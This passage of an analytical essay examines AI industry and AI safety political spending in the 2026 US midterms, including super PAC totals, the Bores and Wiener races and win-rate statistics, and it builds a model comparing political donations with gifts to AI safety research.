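Transformer criticized this arrangement in the spring, when Public First Action had given at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Since Anthropic's money was off limits, the $5.5 million must have come from donors whom voters could not identify. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It added that Leading the Future named all its donors, although the group also funds a 501(c)(4) that does not.

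Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) organization this way "seems pretty standard". He had given to counter the AI industry's political spending. Transformer conceded that disclosing donors serves a different purpose from disclosing AI safety tests. Campaigns disclose donors to prevent corruption, while AI companies would disclose their safety tests so that outsiders can judge whether a model is dangerous.

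That distinction answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but voters still have a reason to want the donors' names. Many people who worry about AI risk also own shares in AI companies, and voters cannot tell whether the anonymous donors would profit from the rules they promote. Some donors understandably want to stay anonymous, because a public record of political gifts can lose them a government job.

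Leading the Future has also faced accusations of misconduct since the spring. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violates the disclosure rules.

### Why the published totals differ

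Published totals for AI money in the elections range from $48 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. The highest, from technology writer Molly White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines political spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. The article does not split the total, but White later put the crypto share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) takes a $79 million figure from White's spending tracker. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what donors gave, which is much more than the super PACs spent on candidates.

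| Total | As of | Sides of the AI debate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 million (Curi) | October 14 | Safety only | Spending by AI safety groups, plus individuals' gifts |
| $72.3 million (Gage) | November 6 | Both | Super PAC spending on federal candidates: $27.9 million by industry groups, $44.4 million by groups that favor regulation |
| $79 million (Stan) | November 5 | Both | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
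| Over $180 million (Campaign Legal Center) | September 29 | Both | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, spent or not |
| $250 million (White) | November 4 | Both, plus crypto | Super PAC spending by the two industries |

Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, but that figure counts gifts received, not election spending. It includes Anthropic's first $20 million, which the group could not spend on elections. The federal totals exclude state elections, where AI companies, mainly Meta and Google, had put in more than $20 million by August, according to Jenkins.

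Counting only super PAC spending, the groups that favor regulation outspent their opponents by about 60 percent. Many donors had expected the reverse, because Leading the Future began with around $100 million. But it held back much of its money and finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank.

### Gifts from AI company employees

Gifts made directly to candidates are much easier to trace. Transformer searched FEC records for gifts from people who listed Anthropic as their employer and found 302 gifts to campaigns, totaling more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. The median donor gave $6,500 in total, but the average was more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors.

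The average is so much higher because a few people gave to many candidates. The three largest donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together about a third of the total. Since nobody may give one candidate more than $7,000, the largest donor must have supported at least 21 candidates. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, gave more than $24,000 to campaigns and also donated to Public First's super PACs.

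OpenAI employees gave less to candidates, a little over $300,000 in 162 gifts, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future about 80 times as much as all of these employees combined.

The data has some errors and gaps. It lists one person under OpenAI for $17,500 of gifts made after that person moved to Anthropic in 2024, and it omits some gifts below the $200 reporting threshold. The count also stops before the summer, so it misses most of the campaign.

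Anthropic employees gave the most to two state legislators who had written AI safety laws and were running for the House. Alex Bores of New York received $186,000 and Scott Wiener of California more than $110,000. Together they received about a third of the money.

### The Bores and Wiener races

Bores wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that New York adopted in December 2025. He then ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary would decide who went to Congress. Leading the Future made him its main target.

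*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total because it includes other super PACs that supported him, such as Dream NYC, which Anthropic employee Daniel Ziegler created. It puts AI groups' spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

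Bores lost on June 23, finishing a close second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but that spending may not have caused his loss. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the heavy advertising mainly seemed to make Bores better known in a crowded field.

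The result also changed little for AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety, and said on election night that he would not take instructions from either AI company. Manhattan would have sent a supporter of AI regulation to Congress whichever man won. At most, the $19 million could have helped the safety side by electing Bores, who would probably have made AI his main subject, instead of Lasher, who agreed with him on most AI policy.

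Both sides were also trying to influence politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show politicians they would be attacked if they regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show them they would have support. Public First probably gained more from the fight. It said it raised $20 million in the ten days before June 30, which included the primary, and its organizers credited anger at the industry's spending.

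Hard money played a comparatively small part. The $186,000 from Anthropic employees was about 1 percent of what the super PACs spent for Bores, although he controlled how it was spent. He could not use any money his donors had given for the general election in the primary. The super PACs' support also drew criticism. Opponents accused Bores of depending on billionaires, and a watchdog group said Dream NYC's ties to his campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

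Wiener, whom Public First supported, had a quieter race and won California's 11th District, in San Francisco, in November. As a state senator, he wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill on advanced AI that California's governor vetoed, and later led the effort to pass a narrower law, SB 53. Three days after the New York primary, Rogelberg wrote that it was the only race so far in which the two AI camps had fought each other, so Wiener had not by then faced an attack like the one on Bores.

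Each of these two candidates had written a well-known AI law, and Anthropic employees and Public First supported both. One lost and the other won. A donor cannot tell from these results whether the money helped, because neither race shows what would have happened without it.

### The November results

Democrats won both the House and the Senate, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The table shows what happened to the main candidates whom AI groups supported or opposed, except most of those in safe seats.

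| Group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, supporting | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (all R) |
| Public First, supporting | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener (all D); Pete Ricketts (R) | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer (all R) |
| Guardrails Alliance, opposing | None | Jon Husted, Aaron Flint, Jay Feely, Laurie Buckhout (all R); Jimmy Gomez (D) |
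| Tomorrow Together, opposing | None | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan (all R) |

Leading the Future's most expensive loss was the Senate race in South Carolina. Stan reports that the group's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On the day of that election, voters in ten states rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

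All ten candidates targeted by the two groups that attacked the industry's allies lost, but nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Gage reports eleven losses among eleven targets, which counts Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him.

Party explains the results in the table much better than AI money does. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the right result for 19 of the 21 candidates. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat whom Leading the Future supported won, and the Republican whom Public First supported lost.

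The two exceptions are Ricketts, who kept his Senate seat in Nebraska and so reduced Republican losses, and Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who lost his seat. Gomez's loss is the most interesting case for Guardrails Alliance because a national swing toward Democrats does not explain it. But it is a single race, and an incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

Public First's support for Republicans went badly, but the decision may have been reasonable at the time. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party is likely to hold that many seats alone. A safety group with allies only among Democrats would have trouble getting legislation passed, even after a year like 2026.

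### Safe seats and competitive races

White argues that the win rates political groups like to advertise mean little unless they separate safe seats from competitive ones. Her tracker in *Election results* treats a race as competitive if independent forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Super PACs support sure winners partly to earn their gratitude, and the wins also improve the group's record.

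The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organizations had called by November 4. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was crypto money, including $64 million for Husted in Ohio, so these figures are weak evidence about AI groups. White's count also combines the AI industry's super PACs with the safety groups, which had opposite goals.

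Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, where they had a high win rate. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come. Public First had supported candidates in eleven races, and only Bores lost.

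Public First won ten of its eleven races, but super PACs on the safety side spent about two thirds of their money on the one they lost. In late June, Rogelberg put their total spending at nearly $28 million, of which about $19 million had gone to that race.

### What win rates can show

A group's win rate measures how often its candidates beat their opponents. Measuring the effect of the group's money would require comparing how the same candidates did with and without it, which nobody can observe directly.

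Suppose a super PAC supports 20 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning without its help. It can expect 18 wins even if its ads do nothing. If the ads raise each candidate's chance to 92 percent, it can expect 18.4 wins. Luck often changes the total by one or two races, so the extra 0.4 would be undetectable in a single election.

Close races are better for measuring the effect of political money, but one election has too few of them. If 20 candidates each have an even chance, advertisements that raise each candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points would increase the expected number of wins from 10 to 11, while luck typically moves the total by about two. Leading the Future lost three competitive races. If its candidates had even chances and its money had no effect, it would lose all three about one time in eight.

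The ten defeats of the industry's allies are more striking, but the national swing could have produced them. If each ally had an 80 percent chance of losing anyway, and the results were unrelated, all ten would lose about 11 percent of the time. But the same swing hurt nearly all of them, so their results were related and the chance of ten defeats was higher than that.

The choice of races can also hide the effect of spending. A group that spends only where its candidate is slightly behind will lose most of its races, even if it narrows every gap. Bores lost with $19 million in support, but he might have lost by much more without it.

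AI money did not reliably win seats for either side. Heavy spending did not save Graham in a hostile year, and the largest attack of the cycle did not scare Lasher away from AI regulation. The money may still have moved some races by two or three points, which would be enough to matter in a close one.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts with and without AI spending, or from testing advertisements on randomly chosen voters. Any such study would also have to account for the advertisements' subjects. Researchers who had collected more than 175 of them by August told Jenkins that most did not present AI as a campaign issue. If advertisements about the cost of living help a candidate win, that win does not show that voters want AI regulation.

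Polls gave mixed results on how much voters cared about AI. In an exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results. Earlier in the year, a survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's.

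Win rates cannot measure deterrence, because it works on politicians who never face an attack. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he gave to candidates of both parties because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence on AI. If gifts like his gave some legislators the confidence to support an AI bill, or if Leading the Future frightened others out of supporting one, the effect would appear in votes in Congress, not in election results. Both political groups plan to continue into the 2028 elections, so members of the new Congress will vote on AI knowing that either side may spend millions in their next race.

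## Whether an individual's dollar does more here

One election cannot show whether political gifts do more good than other gifts, but donors still have to decide where to give. The argument that individuals should fund politics and advocacy has four premises:

1. A dollar for advocacy or politics does at least as much good as a dollar for research.
2. Large funders cannot or will not pay for this work.
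3. Other individuals and companies will not fill the gap.
4. The advantage is big enough to outweigh the lost tax deduction.

A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. A gift that does ten times as much good as a research grant is still worth making if there is a 50% chance that somebody else would have paid. The premises fit some gifts better than others, so an argument that works for a House campaign may fail for a super PAC.

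### Advocacy compared with research

In 2026, some advocates urged donors to stop giving to AI safety research and support 501(c)(4) organizations instead. They argued that an AI company can ignore even the best safety research if using it would take time or money, while a law can make every company use it. A law can also slow development, which gives researchers more time to solve the remaining problems.

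They backed this up by comparing funding for safety research and researcher training with spending on lobbying, which differed greatly. Four charities that do such research or training (FAR.AI, Redwood Research, BlueDot Impact and MATS) had each received about $25 million to $40 million in grants the year before.

| Organization | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eleven large technology companies, combined | More than $105 million |
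| Nvidia | $4.95 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 |

The gap of more than 300 to one between the first and last rows exaggerates the imbalance on AI, because large technology companies also lobby on taxes, antitrust and many other subjects, and the last row covers only one safety group. OpenAI outspent that group by nearly ten to one, which is a fairer comparison. The figures are also out of date, since Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026.

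The effect of the industry's money is harder to judge. Nvidia spent about seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators from the two chambers then dropped it. The act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain foreign countries. However, the industry failed to stop the AI safety laws in California and New York, although New York's passed in a weakened form.

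A spending gap does not show what the next dollar would achieve. Safety groups may spend little because nobody has funded some projects that would easily succeed, or because there are few good lobbyists to hire. Research and advocacy also depend on each other, since a law requiring companies to use safety methods does little good if nobody has developed methods that work. A good advocacy group could plausibly do as much per dollar as a good research group, but the budget figures cannot show that it does several times as much.

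### Three estimates with three baselines

Several people have estimated how much better a donor can do than by supporting the usual recipients.

| Source | Estimate | Gift | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman, October 2025 | About 5 times | Some gifts to politicians and PACs | The best 501(c)(4) organizations |
| Coefficient Giving, October 2025 | 2 to 5 times | Grants it recommends to outside donors | Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants |
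| Neyman, December 2025 | About 25 times | Alex Bores's campaign | Standard AI safety charities |

Stein-Perlman gave his figure in a reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. He did not publish a calculation, but offered to advise people who could legally give and wanted to donate at least $20,000.

Coefficient Giving did not publish a calculation either, but it gave reasons. Besides pointing to the gaps that Good Ventures leaves and policy groups' need for several funders, it argued that new donors can correct its mistakes. It admitted that it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and was glad that another fund had already been supporting that work. Its last reason was that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety. That may be a good reason to give to AI safety, but it applies equally to Good Ventures,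 so it cannot explain why outside donors would do better. Coefficient also has an interest in the answer, since it wants donors to use its advice.

Nobody has estimated how the best 501(c)(4) organizations compare with Good Ventures' marginal grants, so multiplying the first two estimates doesn't show that political gifts are 10 to 25 times as good as those grants. If the organizations are half as good as the grants, Stein-Perlman's political gifts are 2.5 times as good as the grants, and if they are twice as good, the figure is 10. The grants that Coefficient recommends are also not necessarily political, and many may go to charities.

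The third estimate comes from Eric Neyman, who organized a group to compare political donations. He lowered his figure from 25 to about 10 for donors who care only about preventing AI systems from taking over. His 25 coincidentally matches the top of the multiplied range, but it doesn't confirm that range, because he used a different baseline. His views and Stein-Perlman's are also not independent, since he thanked Stein-Perlman for comments on his earlier analysis.

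### The calculation for one campaign

Neyman is the only one of the three who published his steps. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated what it would cost to raise Bores's chance of winning the Democratic primary by one percentage point:

- About 90,000 people would vote, and Bores had a 1.6 percent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
- Each extra vote would cost about $300, three times Neyman's usual figure for a primary. A thousand votes would therefore cost $300,000, or about $190,000 per percentage point.
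- Early gifts are worth about twice as much, because strong fundraising attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. That lowers the cost to about $95,000.
- The more Bores raised, the more the industry's super PAC might spend against him. Neyman took off 10 percent for this, which brings the cost to about $105,000.

Gifts on the day Bores entered the race were worth slightly more, at $85,000 per point. At that price, the comparison is between electing Bores and other uses of $8.5 million. Neyman guessed that this sum could create about ten new careers in AI governance, and thought electing Bores would probably do substantially more good. He also guessed that electing Bores would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster by 1 in 5,000. There is far less evidence for that number than for the cost of a vote.

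Michael Dickens, a donor who has written a report on AI safety advocacy, checked the first part of the calculation in *Epistemic Spot Check* and found the structure reasonable but the result less certain. His middle range was wide, from $36,000 to $380,000 per point, mainly because the cost of a vote is hard to know. He thought 10 percent was too small an allowance for opposing money but had no evidence for a better figure. He did not estimate how a member of Congress changes legislation, or how legislation changes the risk from AI.

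By April 2026, a donation to Alex Bores's campaign achieved less than before. Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) estimated that $3,500 would now bring about five votes instead of twelve and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is about $350,000 per point, more than three times the earlier price. The last fundraising report before the primary had passed, so new gifts no longer helped Bores win endorsements. Outside groups had also spent more than Neyman expected, which left fewer voters to persuade. He still thought the campaign was the best opportunity available, partly because a win would make Leading the Future look weak.

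Neyman had given Bores only a 30 percent chance of winning, so the defeat does not prove Neyman wrong. A bigger problem for his estimate is that a gift to Bores could do good only to the extent that Bores would have been better than Micah Lasher, who, according to Rogelberg, promised to pursue the same AI agenda. Donors could have partly foreseen this similarity from Lasher's record.

Campaigns refund general election donations if the candidate loses the primary, so a gift's expected cost is less than its face value. At a 20 percent chance of winning the primary, the $3,500 general election half of a $7,000 gift to Bores had an expected cost of only $700. The full $7,000 still appeared in his first fundraising report, and Neyman thought this signal of strength provided at least half the value of an early gift. The general election half was therefore more than twice as valuable per expected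 dollar as the primary half.

### What large funders leave undone

The claim that large funders cannot pay is strongest for campaigns, where the law bars foundations from giving and caps what everyone else can give. It is weaker for lobbying groups, because Coefficient Giving has its own 501(c)(4) organization, so part of the funding gap there reflects its choices.

Coefficient funds a good deal of AI policy work, more than the advocates who urged donors to leave research reported. They searched a list of 158 grants that Coefficient had made for AI work in 2025 and found only three for policy. A reader pointed out at least five more, each above $1 million, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The recipients the reader named appear to be charities, however, so these grants don't show that Coefficient funds much lobbying by 501(c)(4)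 organizations.

Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, raised the more basic objection that many advocacy groups are short of money even though they are charities, which foundations can legally support. He judged that every charity on his shortlist deserved more funding. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which had no support from grantmakers. It organizes protests and letters to Congress about particular bills and has hired a full-time lobbyist. Another charity, the AI Policy Institute, polls the public on AI and takes the results to policymakers. It was seeking money toward a 2026 budget of $3.87 million.

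If foundations underfund these charities, the law cannot be the main reason. Funders' fear of clumsy advocacy may matter more. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. An individual can donate to an advocacy charity and still deduct the gift. Dickens also had a practical reason to prefer charities, because most of his charitable money was already in a donor-advised fund.

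Advocates of 501(c)(4) giving reply that a group's legal form still predicts who else might fund it. A foundation could choose to give PauseAI US general support, but it could not do the same for a 501(c)(4) organization. This is a good reason to expect the funding gap for charities to close first, but it does not help a donor choose between two groups that are both short of money today.

### Whether other donors would have paid

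Many individuals now give to AI politics. By the second quarter of 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given more than $2 million to the Public First PAC, according to Axios. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that one OpenAI employee gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, the super PAC that supported Bores. Anthropic set up a PAC funded by its employees, which had raised $119,019 when Transformer wrote about it in May.

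Because of the limits on campaign gifts, this new wealth can't meet every funding need. Mission Local counted 34 Anthropic employees who had given Scott Wiener about $200,000. That averages almost $5,900 each, so most of them could give him little more, however rich they became, and further direct contributions to his campaign had to come mostly from new donors.

Large donors are also giving to advocacy charities. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes a campaign to raise $6 million for its work, which now includes urging governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the goal, and soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

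The small donors could not have known this was coming, but it probably reduced the value of their gifts. The anonymous donor's offer was close to the amount MIRI still needed, so if small donors had given another $1 million, that donor might have given less. Moskovitz's gift was more than five times what all 350 gave together. But a huge gift from one person can also bring a charity close to failing the public support test, which makes small gifts more useful because they help it pass.

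Other donors will probably become more likely to fund lobbying groups in 2027, when many Anthropic employees can first sell their shares. A donor who wants to fill a gap in lobbying funding therefore has a reason to give before then.

### Judging lobbyists

Choosing a good lobbying group is hard, even for a donor who is sure that lobbying matters. Dickens pointed out that most information about whether political work succeeds comes from the people who do it, and he did not trust them to judge their own work. His tentative favorite among the 501(c)(4) organizations was ControlAI, largely because it writes openly about its work, but it was accepting only gifts of at least $100,000.

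The usual measures of advocacy work are weak evidence of its impact. The Center for AI Policy held hundreds of meetings and changed draft bills, but a former employee concluded that the staff did not really know whether the work had made a difference.

Research is also hard to evaluate, but other experts can read it. Political advisers often have to keep the reasons for their recommendations private, because candidates and lawmakers would not want them published. Neyman wrote that he could say little about other political opportunities because most were sensitive. Small donors therefore have to trust the adviser, while someone giving $20,000 or more may get to hear the reasons in private.

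Campaign gifts are somewhat easier to check. A donor can see whether a candidate has won an election before, written relevant laws, and raised enough money to compete. Carrick Flynn had never held office, and some of his donors later concluded that they should look for candidates who had already won an election. Bores and Wiener both met that standard.

### Backlash

Political money can also do harm. Leicht, in *The Flood*, argued that spending concentrated in a few well-known groups gives opponents an easy target. The industry spent less than half as much opposing Bores as the safety side spent supporting him. Leicht reported that the fighting had led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on AI.

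A donor who funds an advocacy group also pays for its strategy, which may be wrong. In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law in exchange for overriding many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the deal and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who said he liked the draft, feared the advertisements would discourage other politicians from proposing compromises on AI safety. Donors who expected a better deal later would have been glad to pay for the advertisements, but those who shared Leicht's concern would have wanted them to fail.

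The evidence on backlash is mixed. Neyman thought Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores by bringing him favorable national coverage, which was partly why he raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent. But his contacts in Washington told him the attacks were also frightening other politicians, as the group intended. After the primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) did not present the result as a sign that future candidates would avoid supporting AI safety. Fear of a super PAC can also fade. White thinks Fairshake has much less power over Congress now that so many of its expensive candidates have lost.

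Leicht still wanted donors to be involved in politics, but he wanted them to fund a wider range of groups, including some that conservatives or pro-technology moderates would trust, and to promise the money early so that founders had time to build them. He expected little from adding money to races where both sides were already spending heavily. This fits the Bores campaign, where Neyman's own estimates fell as the spending rose.

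### A simple model

A donor can combine the premises in one formula:

score = effect × (1 − chance that others would have paid) ÷ tax break-even

"Effect" is how much good a dollar does compared with a dollar given to a research charity. The tax break-even adjusts for the lost deduction. It was 1.52 in the earlier example of a $1 million cash gift, but the table uses 1.54, the top-bracket figure for one more dollar. A score of 1 means the gift does as much good as a research gift that costs the donor the same.

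The effects and chances in this table are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| Gift | Effect | Chance others would have paid | Tax break-even | Score | Effect needed for a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped gift to a campaign | 4 | 20% | 1.54 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Gift to a super PAC | 2 | 60% | 1.54 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) organization | 2.5 | 40% | 1.54 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Small gift to a charity near its support limit | 1.44 | 25% | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

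The campaign figure of 4 is cautious by Neyman's standards. At his April price, his December estimates of 25 and 10 would fall to about 7.5 and 3, without counting his higher opinion of what a win would achieve. The super PAC's effect is half the campaign's because its money buys less, and its chance of replacement is the highest because one rich donor can supply the whole sum. Stein-Perlman would probably choose a much higher figure for the best campaigns. If they were five times as good as the 501(c)(4) organization in the table, their effect would be 12.5 and their score about 6.5.

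The charity's figure of 1.44 includes the extra foundation money that a small gift allows. Each donated dollar lets the foundation give the charity $2.19 more. If the charity is as good as the research charity used for comparison, and the foundation's next-best grant is 80 percent as good, moving that $2.19 to the charity adds 0.44 to the value of the original dollar.

If the charity's advocacy is twice as valuable as research, and the foundation would otherwise have funded ordinary research, the effect rises to 4.19 and the score to 3.1, the highest of the four. The donor also keeps the deduction. But few charities are in this position, because it requires a foundation that would give more if not for the support test.

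Taxes matter less to many donors with ordinary incomes. A couple who take the standard deduction and have already used their $2,000 allowance for charitable gifts have a break-even of 1. Their scores would be 3.2 for the campaign, 1.5 for the 501(c)(4) organization and 0.8 for the super PAC. But an Anthropic employee whose shares would be matched three-for-one if given to charity would score well below 1 on all three if they used those shares to pay for the political gift.

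The formula leaves out some benefits and drawbacks. If another donor would have made the same gift, that donor can use the money to do some good elsewhere, so the scores are slightly too low for gifts that someone else would probably have made. Political gifts can also hurt a donor's career. Neyman thought a gift to Bores was worth that risk for most technical researchers but a close call for people who work on AI policy.

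Backlash could matter more than either. If each political gift had a one in five chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, the scores would fall by 40 percent, to about 1.2 for the campaign, 0.6 for the 501(c)(4) organization and 0.3 for the super PAC.

The inputs also affect each other. If five funders have turned down a lobbying group, an individual can be fairly sure that nobody else will fund it. Setting the chance of other funding to zero raises the score of the 501(c)(4) gift from 1.0 to 1.6. But the refusals are also evidence that the group is not very good, and if its effect is 1.5 instead of 2.5, the score falls back to 1.0.
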